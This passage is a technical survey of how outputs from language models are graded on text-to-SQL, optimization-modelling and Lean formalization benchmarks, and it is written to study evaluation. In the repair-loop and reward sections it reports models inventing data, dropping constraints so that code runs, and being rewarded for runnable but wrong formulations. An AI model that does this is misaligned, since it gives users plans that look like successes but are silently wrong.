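An average of 42 databases remained per query. A generated query had to return the same result as the gold query on all of them. These databases distinguished more than 99% of the near copies from the gold queries, compared with about 95% for Spider's original databases.

Zhong and colleagues then graded queries from 21 systems. On average, 6.5% of the queries passed on the original database but failed on the larger collection, rising to 11.0% for the hardest questions. The ranking of the systems hardly changed overall, but it changed more on the hardest questions.

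The collection still missed some errors. One gold query counted dogs younger than the average age, and a near copy used `<=` instead of `<`. Only a database containing a dog of exactly average age can distinguish the two, and random generation almost never produces one. The collection also covers every part of the gold query but not necessarily every part of the generated one, so it could miss an unusual condition that a language model added.

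Random data can cause false rejections too. In a database of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" should mean the same thing, but a random generator may create an impossible game in which the team with more points lost. A query that tests one condition could then fail because the reference query tests the other.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

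*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to search for a database on which the two queries give different results, instead of generating databases that may not reveal a difference. It replaces the entries of a small database with unknowns and builds a logical formula that is true when the results differ. The solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. If one query selects rows with `id > 1` and the other selects rows with `id > 2`, the solver finds a database with a single row whose `id` is 2.

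SpotIt first searches databases with at most one row per table, then raises the limit to as many as five. When the solver finds a database on which the two queries appear to differ, SpotIt runs both queries on it to confirm the difference. If the search finds nothing, the queries are known to be equivalent only for databases up to the size tested. The query still passes in that case, as it does if the search runs out of time or the query uses a feature that SpotIt can't translate.

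Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this to ten systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. Scores fell by between 9.8 and 13.5 percentage points. CSC-32B fell from 71.3% to 58.8% and from first place to third. When the researchers also tried each separating database on the other systems' queries, CSC-32B's score fell further, to 57.8%, and it came fourth. Successful searches took less than four seconds on average, so running time is not much of an obstacle. Coverage is a bigger one, because SpotIt could handle at least 93% of the relevant BIRD queries from each system, but only 50.9% and 60.9% of those from the two systems tested on the harder Spider 2.0.

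The drop in scores overstates the share of generated queries that were wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the newly rejected CSC-32B queries by hand. The generated query was at fault in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was at fault in the other 64%. In total, 207 of CSC-32B's queries passed the usual check but failed the search. If the sample is representative, only about 54 of these were real errors, which account for 3.5 of the 13.5 percentage points by which the score dropped.

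One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query was meant to exclude two codes for normal results, `-` and `+-`, but its condition was `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the second part as false, so the query excludes only the first code. The generated query correctly excluded both. Both queries returned the same date of birth on BIRD's database, so the generated query passed, but it failed a stricter check against the same faulty reference. A more thorough comparison can therefore make grading less accurate when the reference is wrong.

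*SpotIt+* (2026), from the same group, adds constraints on the data so that the databases it finds are more realistic, which should help with cases like the impossible basketball game. Asking a language model to invent a separating database seems to be a poor substitute for using a solver. In *The Stochastic Shift*, this method wrongly rejected about 32% of correct queries.

*Bound to be Complete* (2026) presents a checker that either finds a database on which two queries return different results or establishes that the queries are equivalent, and tests it on 997 pairs of queries derived from Spider. No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries, so such a guarantee can only cover a restricted class. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) points out that a limited search gives only a limited guarantee, even when a solver performs it.

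*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) generates the test database from the question instead of the gold query. A language model picks out the relevant tables and fills them with data, and a second step reviews the result and sends it back if it needs correction. A query must match the gold query on both the original database and the new one to pass. On Spider 2.0, this requirement lowered GPT 5.4's score from 40.0% to as little as 25.9%. The gold query still determines the expected result, so faulty references remain a problem. For about one in five questions on BIRD and Spider 2.0, the gold query returned an empty table on the generated database, which makes it easier for a wrong query to match.

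### When the reference answer is wrong

Faulty references are common in optimization too. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), 11 experts looked for errors in the most common benchmarks, and at least three of them confirmed each error. All but one of the benchmarks had an error rate above 15%, and IndustryOR reached 54%. In a month of review for *OptiMind* (2025), academics and doctoral students found errors in 50% of IndustryOR's problems and 41% of OptMATH's.

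*OptiMind* counts not only wrong reference answers but also missing data, ambiguous descriptions, infeasible problems and confusion over whether variables should be whole numbers, so these figures don't mean that half of the reference answers are wrong numbers. In some of these cases no single answer is right, and all of them can make the score of a good output depend on luck.

Several teams have published corrected versions of the benchmarks, so two scores on a benchmark of the same name may come from different questions or different answers. *Solver-Informed RL* corrects NL4OPT and IndustryOR and describes the errors as "minor". The *OptiMind* reviewers then documented five remaining problems in that corrected IndustryOR. MAMO-ComplexLP has 211 problems in *Solver-Informed RL* and 203 in *OPT-Engine*.

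The most detailed audit of database benchmarks is *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent examined each question and gold query, running queries of its own to test them, and human experts reviewed everything it flagged. The audit found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow.

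Some of the errors are simple. One gold query gives a location's latitude and longitude in the wrong order. Another counts kindergarten, although the question is about grades 1 to 12. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow examples, a query has to remove quotation marks from its results to pass, although the question doesn't mention this requirement.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin, Zhu and colleagues took 100 BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them and regraded 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. CHESS's 19-point gain is hard to dismiss, but I wouldn't rely on the exact ranks, because with 100 questions a few changed verdicts can move a system several places.

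The corrections changed verdicts in both directions. On 12 questions where the researchers changed only the gold query, the verdict on CHESS's answer changed from wrong to right, and in 11 of those cases its query had been correct. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had two answers change from right to wrong because it had made the same mistake as the human annotator, leaving `DISTINCT` out of a count.

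Audits differ on how many examples are faulty. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 examples in BIRD's development set, or about 27%, while Jin, Zhu and colleagues corrected 48% of their sample. Part of the difference may come from how strictly each team treats ambiguous questions.

Faulty references limit the score that even a perfect system could achieve. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 36 questions on which all ten systems passed the usual check but their search found a difference from the gold query. The gold query was faulty in 31 cases, and the systems were wrong in two. On another 294 questions, CSC-32B and at least eight of the nine other systems failed the usual check. If most of those failures also come from faulty references, a perfect system would score little more than 80% on BIRD.

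### Scoring the parts of a model

A single number also doesn't show where a model went wrong. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) therefore scores the variables, constraints and objective separately. For constraints, recall is the share of the reference's constraints that the output includes, and precision is the share of the output's constraints that appear in the reference.

They illustrate this with a problem about assigning aircraft to routes. The language model's formulation had exactly the right objective value. It included the constraints on availability and demand, but missed the capacity constraint and the requirement that certain variables be 0 or 1. It also added a constraint that the reference didn't have. Its constraint recall was therefore 2 out of 4 and its precision 2 out of 3.

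In the bakery example, recall would reveal the missing cake limit but not the swapped profits, which leave all the constraints correct. For errors like that, Refai and Ahmed compare the generated objective with the correct one on sample plans and calculate the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. The correct objective gives 12 for four cakes and 8 for four loaves, while the swapped one gives 8 and 12. The error over these two plans is 4, compared with 0 for a correct objective.

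Refai and Ahmed tested three language models on four problems with six styles of prompt, and found that solution quality depended mainly on including all the constraints and getting their numbers right. Four problems are too few to show how well this holds in general.

Component scores also depend on the output being built in roughly the same way as the reference. A direct comparison of the numbers would count the half-hour version of the labour constraint, $2x+2y\le8$, as an error, although it allows the same plans. The scores are therefore more useful for finding errors in a model than for deciding whether it is correct.

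### Right answers that take too long

Models that are built differently can return the same value but take very different amounts of time to solve. In one EfficientOpt task, several production units share a limited supply of labour. GPT-5.5 wrote a model with a variable for each way that each unit could operate. The expert's model has one variable for the price of labour and one for each unit, and a mathematical result called duality guarantees that it has the same optimal value. Li and colleagues found that Gurobi took about 236 times as long to solve GPT-5.5's model. Both models pass answer comparison, although a component score would show almost no overlap between them.

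In another task, departments move to new cities and pay for communication between them. GPT-5.5 required the variables for each pair of departments to be 0 or 1. The expert allowed fractions but added constraints that force the right values, which removes much of the solver's search. GPT-5.5's version took about 178 times as long to solve.

These cases are extreme, but for each of the 11 language models tested on this benchmark, most of the programs with the right value took longer to solve than the expert's. The slowest tenth of the correct programs accounted for roughly 70% of the solver time. Size predicted speed poorly, since 57% of the correct programs with fewer variables and linear constraints than the expert's still took longer to solve.

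Li and colleagues built each task around a technique that suits it and didn't tell the language models which one, so the gap is probably wider here than on ordinary problems. Solver time also excludes preparing the data and building the model, and some programs that solved faster took long enough on those steps to lose their advantage.

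## Repairing or training until the output runs

A program that crashes usually produces an error message, and a language model can often use that message to fix the program. In a repair loop, software runs the output, returns any error to the language model and asks for a corrected version, until an output runs or the loop reaches its limit. Developers can use the same feedback in training, by rewarding a language model when its code runs or returns the right value. Both methods can greatly raise the share of outputs that run, but the share of correct outputs doesn't always rise with it.

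### How a repair loop works

Some errors are easy to repair. If the bakery code fails only because of the typo `2*yy`, Python's error message shows which variable is undefined, and deleting one letter makes the code run and produce the correct output.

A solver status is harder to act on, because "infeasible" doesn't point to a line of code. Lian and colleagues therefore add a diagnosis to the message. For an infeasible model, they have the solver find a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together. For an unbounded model, they list the variables that can grow without limit. In the bakery model with no labour constraint, that variable is the number of loaves. A language model that receives this message might reread the request and add the four hours of labour, or it might make up a limit of 1,000 loaves. The loop would end either way, because the bakery model would then have an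 optimal solution.

The loop can do harm when the request itself is impossible, as with the bakery that promised 6 loaves. If the loop treats infeasibility as an error, the language model has to remove it, and the easiest way is to delete the constraint for the promised loaves. The code then runs and returns a plan for four cakes, and the owner never learns of the conflict. Every problem that Ayoughi and colleagues used has a solution, so their scores can't measure this harm.

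To repair code, Lian and colleagues' system gives a language model the request, the failed code and the error, with an instruction to write new code that avoids the error. The repair prompt includes no instruction to check the new code against the request. In a later repair stage, the researchers saw language models invent data values, so they added a check that blocks any repair that redefines the data.

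### Running and being correct as two factors

If an output has to run before it can count as correct, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{runs}) \times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{runs}).$$

The share of all outputs that are correct is the execution rate multiplied by the share of runnable outputs that are correct. If 80% of outputs run and 60% of those are correct, 48% of all outputs are correct.

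A repair loop directly affects the share of outputs that run. It also affects accuracy among runnable outputs, because that group now includes the repaired ones. If the repaired outputs are wrong more often than those that ran at the first attempt, accuracy among runnable outputs falls, even though no correct output has become wrong.

### The EXEOS study

Ayoughi and colleagues measured both factors with EXEOS, their system for turning written requests into AMPL models or Python programs. EXEOS first has a language model pick out the objective, parameters, variables and constraints, and rewrite the request around them. It then prepares the data in a separate file, generates the AMPL or Python, and runs the solver. If the solver reports an error, the language model gets its latest attempt and the error message and tries again, up to five times.

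The researchers tested each language with the structuring step on and off and with the repair loop on and off, in every combination, which gave eight settings. They used 60 public problems, in areas such as scheduling and facility location, and six supply-chain problems from Kinaxis. Four language models each made five attempts at every problem in every setting, for a total of 10,560 outputs. For outputs that ran, the researchers computed the relative error and counted how many had an error of exactly zero.

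Each combination of setting and language model has 300 outputs on the public problems. The table shows results for two Google models writing AMPL from unstructured requests.

| Language model | Repair | Ran | Exact answers | Exact among those that ran | Exact among all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No | 121 | 84 | 69% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 251 | 106 | 42% | 35% |
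| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 236 | 176 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 280 | 165 | 59% | 55% |

For Gemini 1.5 Flash, repair more than doubled the number of runnable outputs but added only 22 exact answers. Overall accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, while accuracy among runnable outputs fell by 27. The median relative error after repair was 3%, which is too large for rounding to explain the many inexact answers.

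Gemini 2.5 Pro had 11 fewer exact answers with repair. The repair loop can't have caused this by spoiling good outputs, because it stops changing an output once that output runs. The researchers generated new outputs for each setting, so we would expect some difference by chance. If we treat the outputs as independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 12 answers, so chance could easily produce a drop of 11. By the same calculation, the gain of 22 for Gemini 1.5 Flash is just under two standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

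Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an extreme case. Across all 16 pairs of public results that differ only in repair, repair raised the number of runnable outputs from 3,277 to 4,019 out of 4,800, and the number of exact answers from 2,041 to 2,472. Accuracy among runnable outputs hardly changed, at 62.3% without repair and 61.5% with it, and it fell in nine pairs and rose in seven. So on average the extra runnable outputs were nearly as accurate as the others.

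### Why accuracy among runnable outputs can mislead

Suppose a language model handles 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones. On the first attempt, 40 of the easy outputs run and 36 of those are correct, while 10 of the hard outputs run and 3 of those are correct. Accuracy among runnable outputs is 39 out of 50, or 78%.

If repair now makes every output run, and accuracy stays at 90% for easy requests and 30% for hard ones, the language model answers 45 easy requests and 15 hard ones correctly. The number of right answers rises from 39 to 60, but accuracy among runnable outputs falls to 60%, even though the model is no worse at either kind of request.

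This is a selection effect, because crashes before repair removed most of the hard requests from the calculation. A system's accuracy among runnable outputs could rise if it crashed more often on hard problems. Average relative error has the same weakness when researchers compute it only for outputs that ran. For Gemini 1.5 Flash in the table above, that error rose from 0.59 to 1.40 with repair.

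Accuracy among runnable outputs is still useful to an owner who already has a plan on the screen and wants to know how far to trust it. Overall accuracy, which is how often a request leads to a right answer, matters more to an owner deciding whether to use the system at all. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a plan on the screen is less trustworthy with repair than without it.

Repair can also increase the number of wrong answers that look like successes. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, runnable outputs without an exact answer rose from 37 to 145. Repair therefore turned what would have been error messages into 22 more exact answers and 108 more inexact ones. If an error message does no harm, this is worthwhile only if the harm from an inexact answer is less than about a fifth of the benefit from an exact one. The ratio was much better across all 16 pairs, with 431 more exact answers and 311 more inexact ones.

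### AMPL and Python after repair

The choice of denominator also affects which language scores higher. Ayoughi and colleagues concluded that the best version of EXEOS used AMPL, structuring, repair and a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). They compared it with the same version for Python. The two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, produced 600 outputs in each language on the public problems.

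| Language | Ran | Exact among those that ran | Exact among all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPL | 94.7% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Python | 79.8% | 68.7% | 54.8% |

Among outputs that run, Python's are more often correct, but AMPL has the higher overall rate of correct outputs because far more of its models run. The overall rate is the better guide for choosing a language for the whole system.

However, this comparison puts Python at a disadvantage. Without the structuring step, the same two reasoning models with repair gave exact answers in 392 of 600 Python outputs, or 65.3%, higher than AMPL's 61.5%. The results support using AMPL over Python only if the system structures requests first.

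On the Kinaxis problems, AMPL and Python gave nearly equal results when requests were structured and outputs were repaired. In each language, 80% of outputs ran, and models averaged 19 exact answers in 30 attempts with AMPL and 19.5 with Python. Repair sometimes made no difference on these problems. When o4-mini wrote Python from unstructured requests, 23 of its 30 programs ran without repair and 23 ran with it.

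Ayoughi and colleagues tested the effect of repair in 32 comparisons, 16 on each set of problems. Repair significantly raised the execution rate in 14 and significantly reduced relative error in three, with small or negligible effects. They report that it never made either measure significantly worse.

This last finding is hard to reconcile with the large drop in accuracy for Gemini 1.5 Flash, possibly because the tests could detect only improvements. In a related comparison, 212 outputs from one version ran, compared with 275 from another, and the published p-value is 1.00. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value close to zero. The same problem may affect the earlier finding that Python never had significantly lower relative error than AMPL. With GPT-4o, structured requests and no repair, 131 of 186 runnable Python programs gave exact answers, compared with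 78 of 152 runnable AMPL models.

The four language models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the rates are out of date. The selection effect applies to any model, though it will be small where nearly every first attempt runs.

### What repaired programs get right

Lian and colleagues added their repair loop to a fixed procedure, which makes the loop's effect easier to isolate. They first prompted each language model to understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and check it, in that order. If the code failed, the loop allowed up to three new attempts. The table shows how adding the loop changed the results, with the published percentages converted into numbers of problems.

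| Benchmark | Language model | More outputs that ran | More correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| RetailOpt-190 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 4 |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 3 |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 | 2 |

On the retail problems, the loop raised Claude's execution rate from 93.7% to 99.5%, but its accuracy at the strict tolerance stayed at 31.1%. The 11 additional programs that ran all returned wrong values, although one more answer came within 1% of the reference.

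DeepSeek's results are the best evidence that repair does more than turn crashes into silent failures. The staged prompts had reduced its execution rate from 91.1% to 53.2%, because it often wrote out the mathematics and then failed to turn it into valid Gurobi code. Repair raised the rate to 97.4%. Strict accuracy rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, and accuracy within 1% of the reference rose from 5.8% to 10.5%. By the looser measure, 11 of the 101 programs that ran before repair were correct, as were 9 of the 84 that ran only after it. Both shares are about 11%, so the programs that crashed don't seem to have had worse formulations.

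Repair did recover sound formulations from DeepSeek, but few of its formulations were sound to begin with. Sound formulations were much more common on the shorter MAMO problems, where five of the seven additional runnable programs across both language models were correct. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that repair makes a program run without changing its underlying formulation, so its value depends on how often that formulation is right.

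### Repairing Lean statements

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how feedback from Lean affects the translation of mathematical statements into formal ones. The researchers asked an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They ran the agent on every statement with each of the eight possible combinations of three tools: error messages from Lean, a search tool for definitions, and a specialized model that wrote first drafts. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original.

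Lean's feedback raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, averaged over the combinations of the other two tools. Faithful translations accounted for 27.2 points of this gain, and translations that compiled but failed the test of faithfulness accounted for the other 22.1. The true share of unfaithful translations is probably somewhat lower, because human reviewers judged 13 of the 67 rejected translations from the agent with all three tools to be faithful.

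The agent with no tools shows the same pattern as Gemini 1.5 Flash, though with a much larger benefit. Adding only Lean's feedback increased compiled translations from 54 to 203 and faithful ones from 45 to 127. The share of all 227 statements with a faithful translation rose from 20% to 56%, as 90 statements gained one and 8 lost one. The share of compiled translations that were faithful fell from 83% to 63%, so judging by that share alone would wrongly suggest that feedback made the agent worse.

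The stopping rule may cause some of the bad translations. The agent is instructed to check that its statement is faithful before finishing, but the software ends the run as soon as Lean accepts the statement. A translation that is too weak, or even trivial, can therefore end the run. In one example, the original theorem requires a function to turn every loop in a region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The generated Lean condition doesn't use the original loop and is always true, so half of the theorem's content is missing.

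Longer runs produced faithful translations less often. With Lean's feedback, 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps were faithful, compared with 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Without feedback, the share also fell with length, but less sharply, from 34.5% to 18.9%. Hard statements take more steps, so this doesn't show that each repair moves a statement further from its meaning. A user could still treat a long run as a reason to review the result carefully.

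The search tool partly offset the problem. Adding search to Lean's feedback reduced the number of translations that compiled but were unfaithful from 76 to 57, and slightly raised the number of faithful ones, from 127 to 132. Looking up what a definition means seems to help in a way that an error message can't.

Output from newer language models may need less repair of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also tested models without any tools, and 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled at the first attempt, compared with 23.8% of GPT-5.2's.

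### Rewarding code that runs

Reinforcement learning uses feedback similar to that in a repair loop, but it changes the language model itself rather than a single output. The model writes several programs for a problem, software scores each one, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule, called the reward, determines whether a program that runs but gives the wrong answer scores higher than one that crashes.

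Developers disagree about how to reward code that runs but gives a wrong answer. *PEARL* (2026) requires the code to run but gives credit only for matching the reference value. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives part of the reward for running and part, with weight $w$, for matching the reference value. *MiniOpt* (2026) penalizes a wrong answer slightly less than a crash. The table compares only the rewards for code, not the separate rewards for layout or for the written mathematical model.

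| Result | Answer only | Partial credit for running | Graded penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs and matches the reference | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| Runs with the wrong value | 0 | $1-w$ | −1.5 |
| Fails to run | 0 | 0.1 | −2 |

Early in training, a weak language model may never get a hard problem right. A reward based only on the answer then gives every attempt zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. Partial credit for code that runs at least pushes the model towards working code.

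But it can also favour the wrong formulation. Suppose a language model can write either a complete model of a difficult problem, which runs and is right with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, or a simplified version that always runs but is always wrong. With the answer-only reward, the complete model has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero. With partial credit and $w=0.5$, its expected reward is $p+0.1(1-p)$, compared with 0.5 for the simplified version, so $p$ must be above 44%. With the graded penalties used by *MiniOpt*, the threshold is 12.5%, so the incentive to simplify is much weaker than with an even split between running and matching.

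These thresholds apply to the average reward, and some training methods change the picture by comparing attempts with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a language model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt $i$ then receives the score

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose that none of eight attempts is right, but five run and three crash. With the answer-only reward, all eight get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. With the graded penalties, the five wrong programs get a positive score of about 0.77 each. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between −1.5 and −2, so the wrong programs get exactly the score they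 would have received if all five had been right and the other three had crashed.

### Training on the final answer

*Execution-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that gives no credit for code that merely runs. Its method, EVOM, gives up to 1 point for putting the reasoning and the code in the required layout, and another point if the code runs and its result matches the reference. If the reference result is "infeasible" or "unbounded", a matching solver status earns the second point, so a faithful model of an impossible request can still get full marks.

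EVOM trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, with a limit of 10 seconds per program. The layout reward soon reached its maximum, while the reward for correct answers rose slowly throughout training. Average accuracy on five sets of test problems rose from 42.3% to 60.1%. A version trained to imitate worked solutions and reference code reached 59.4%. The gap is too small to matter, but EVOM needed only the final answers, which are easier to collect than worked solutions.

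These scores use a generous tolerance of 5%. With a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, average accuracy rose from 40.2% to 55.0%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the looser rule. However, the starting scores may be unreliable. On MAMO-EasyLP, a set of simpler problems, the untrained model scored 66.0% at the 5% tolerance and 82.8% at the stricter one. A single set of outputs can't score higher at a stricter tolerance, so at least one figure must come from a different run or be a mistake.

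Training on answers worked much better than imitating code when the solver changed. Both versions were trained with Gurobi and then had to write programs for OR-Tools. EVOM's version solved 77.6% of the problems in NL4OPT, a set of short optimization problems, while the version that had imitated Gurobi code solved 4.9%. Guan and colleagues attribute the low score to imitation of Gurobi's programming interface. The second model may still have learned a good deal about formulating problems, but the score wouldn't reflect that because its code was unusable.

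Two mathematics graduate students reviewed answers to 500 problems from OptiBench, one of the five test sets, to see whether the formulations had improved too. EVOM had raised accuracy on this set from 41.2% to 63.0%. The share of programs with the right objective rose from 81.4% to 87.8%, but the share with correct and complete constraints rose only from 58.3% to 59.7%, which could easily be due to chance. The version that imitated reference code had correct and complete constraints in 78.7% of its programs, although its accuracy was slightly lower than EVOM's, at 61.0%.

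Guan and colleagues see these results as evidence of better mathematical reasoning. The objectives do seem to have improved, but the constraints support that view less. A reward based on the final value is the same whether or not the language model includes a constraint that doesn't affect the answer, such as the bakery's limit of five cakes on a four-hour day.

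## Comparing the output with a reference solution

A grader with a complete reference model can check directly for a constraint that doesn't affect the answer, such as the bakery's cake limit. But a correct output can differ from the reference, so the grader also needs a rule for which differences matter.

### One problem, several correct models

In *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025) write one factory's production problem in three ways: the obvious way, with profits in a different currency, and with entirely different variables. If the bakery problem is rewritten with profits in cents, its objective becomes $300x+200y$. The plan is still four cakes, but the objective value is 1,200 instead of 12.

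The version with different variables is the dual, which asks for prices instead of quantities. Let $u$ be the value of an extra hour of labour and $v$ the value of permission to sell one more cake. The dual is

$$\text{minimize } 4u+5v \quad \text{subject to} \quad u+v\ge 3,\quad u\ge 2,\quad u,v\ge 0.$$

The first constraint requires that the hour and the permission used by a cake together be worth at least the 3 that the cake earns, and the second does the same for a loaf. The best prices are $u=3$ and $v=0$, for a total of 12, which equals the bakery's best profit. A solver can recover the numbers of cakes and loaves from this solution.

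Comparing texts would reject both the dual and the model in cents, while comparing answers rejects only the model in cents. *SOVER* (2026), a method for certifying that one optimization model is a valid reformulation of another, is motivated by the same problem, that equivalent models can return different values if one has a rescaled objective.

### Turning an optimization model into a graph

ORGEval, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues proposed as an alternative to matching answers, treats two models as equivalent only if renaming the variables and reordering the variables and constraints can turn one into the other.

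To test this, ORGEval draws each model as a graph, a set of nodes joined by lines. Each variable and each constraint gets a node. A variable's label contains its coefficient in the objective and whether it must be a whole number, and a constraint's label contains its sign and its right-hand side. A line joins each variable to every constraint in which it appears, and carries the coefficient. The bakery's graph has four nodes:

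| Node | Label | Joined to |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes, $x$ | 3 | Labour, sales |
| Loaves, $y$ | 2 | Labour |
| Labour | ≤ 4 | Cakes, loaves |
| Sales | ≤ 5 | Cakes |

The names only help the reader, and the comparison ignores them. It has to decide whether the two graphs are otherwise the same. No known method is fast for every pair of graphs, so ORGEval uses a variant of the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a shortcut from 1968. Each node starts with a colour that depends on its label. In each round, it gets a new colour that depends on its old one, the colours of its neighbours and the coefficients on the lines between them. The test stops when a round no longer gives different colours to nodes that shared one. If the two graphs then have different collections of colours, they can't match.

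ORGEval rejects both of the faulty bakery models that return 12. The model without the cake limit fails at once because its graph has only three nodes. The model with swapped profits takes one more round to reject, because its graph and the correct one both start with variables labelled 3 and 2 and constraints labelled ≤ 4 and ≤ 5. The variable labelled 3 is joined to both constraints in the correct graph but only to the labour constraint in the faulty one, so its colour changes differently.

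Ignoring variable names can let errors through. Without the cake limit, cakes and loaves would differ only in their profits. A model with the two profits swapped would then have a matching graph, and ORGEval would accept it despite its wrong answer of four loaves. Catching this error requires knowing which variable stands for cakes.

### When the colours are enough

Two graphs can also have the same colours without matching. Suppose a town wants to open as many of six kiosks as possible, but never two neighbours. It can open three if the kiosks stand in one ring, but only two if they stand in two rings of three, because it can open only one in each ring. In both cases, every variable appears in two constraints and every constraint joins two variables, with identical labels throughout. The test gives all the variables one colour and all the constraints another, so it can't distinguish the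 two problems.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that the test gives the right verdict when both models are "symmetric decomposable". A model has this property if, after every node with a unique colour is set aside, the remaining nodes split into groups of equal size, with the same colours in every group, no colour repeated within a group and no line between groups. The bakery model passes because its four nodes all have different colours, which leaves none to group. A model for loading parcels of different weights into identical vans also passes, since each van's nodes form a group and the groups are connected only through the parcels. The kiosk model fails because any such groups would be joined to their neighbours.

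If the colours agree but the generated model lacks this property, ORGEval returns "not equivalent". This is safe as long as the reference has the property, and every reference in the accompanying benchmark, Bench4Opt, has it. Bench4Opt has 394 problem descriptions with their data in separate files. ORGEval fills each pair of models with five random sets of data and compares the graphs each time.

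### What ORGEval gains and what it rejects

Comparing graphs is much faster than solving the models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues timed the comparison on problems from MIPLIB, a public library of optimization problems. It took an average of 0.21 seconds on 25 easy problems, while a solver needed about an hour. It took 32 seconds on 25 unsolved problems, which had no answers to compare.

ORGEval's verdicts also agreed across all five data sets for every model tested. Comparing solver answers was less dependable. Random data made more than 60% of the models infeasible, so they couldn't be compared this way, and about 6% of the rest got conflicting verdicts. But ORGEval's consistency isn't evidence that its verdicts are right. It follows almost directly from ORGEval's definition, because a match based on names and order holds whatever the numbers are.

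Many correct models fail under the narrow rule. The labour constraint can be written as $x+y+s=4$, where $s\ge0$ is the number of unused hours. This allows exactly the same plans, but the extra variable adds a node, so ORGEval rejects it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose this strict rule because such a variable "alters the direct physical meaning" of the description. That argument seems weak for the bakery, where $s$ has an obvious meaning.

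The table applies the two rules to a four-hour day.

| Bakery model | Faithful? | Answer comparison | ORGEval's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Unused hours as a variable | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Labour in half-hours | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Profits in cents | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Cake limit left out | No | Pass | Fail |
| Profits swapped | No | Pass | Fail |

Zhu and Xu measured how often this strictness matters by running their own implementation of an ORGEval-style check on outputs from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5. For 233 outputs, they had proved that the model allowed the same plans as the reference once the variables were matched. The structural check rejected 51 of these, or 22%. Some of these rejections may have been correct because the models' objectives were wrong. At least one was incorrect, because the rejected model also had the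 right objective, best value and best plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that model, which had five yes-or-no variables and 18 constraints. When Claude wrote a model from a more detailed description of the same problem, the check accepted it.

Their proofs show that each constraint in one model follows from a combination of constraints in the other. For example, $2x+2y\le8$ is twice the labour constraint. This approach accepts more reformulations than ORGEval, but it is often inconclusive. The software could match the variables of 571 outputs to the reference, but it determined whether the allowed plans were the same for only 246 of them (43%).

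Because ORGEval is strict, its benchmark scores may understate how many outputs were correct. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 led with 54.8% of outputs accepted, and 2.3% of their outputs failed to compile. The other 43% compiled but didn't match the reference, and some may have been valid reformulations. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 47% and 48%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that these scores are lower because errors build up over long chains of reasoning. Another possibility is that reasoning models reformulate problems more often, which would lower their scores on this measure.

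### Planning problems and unstated goal facts

Matching graphs alone would miss some equivalent formulations of a planning problem. In Blocks World, a standard exercise, a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. Suppose there are two blocks and the request is to put A on B. One file might give the goal as just `(on a b)`, while another might add that B is on the table, nothing is on A and the arm is empty. These goals are equivalent because the extra facts must be true whenever A is on B. If there were a third block, C, the goals could differ, since B might be on C.

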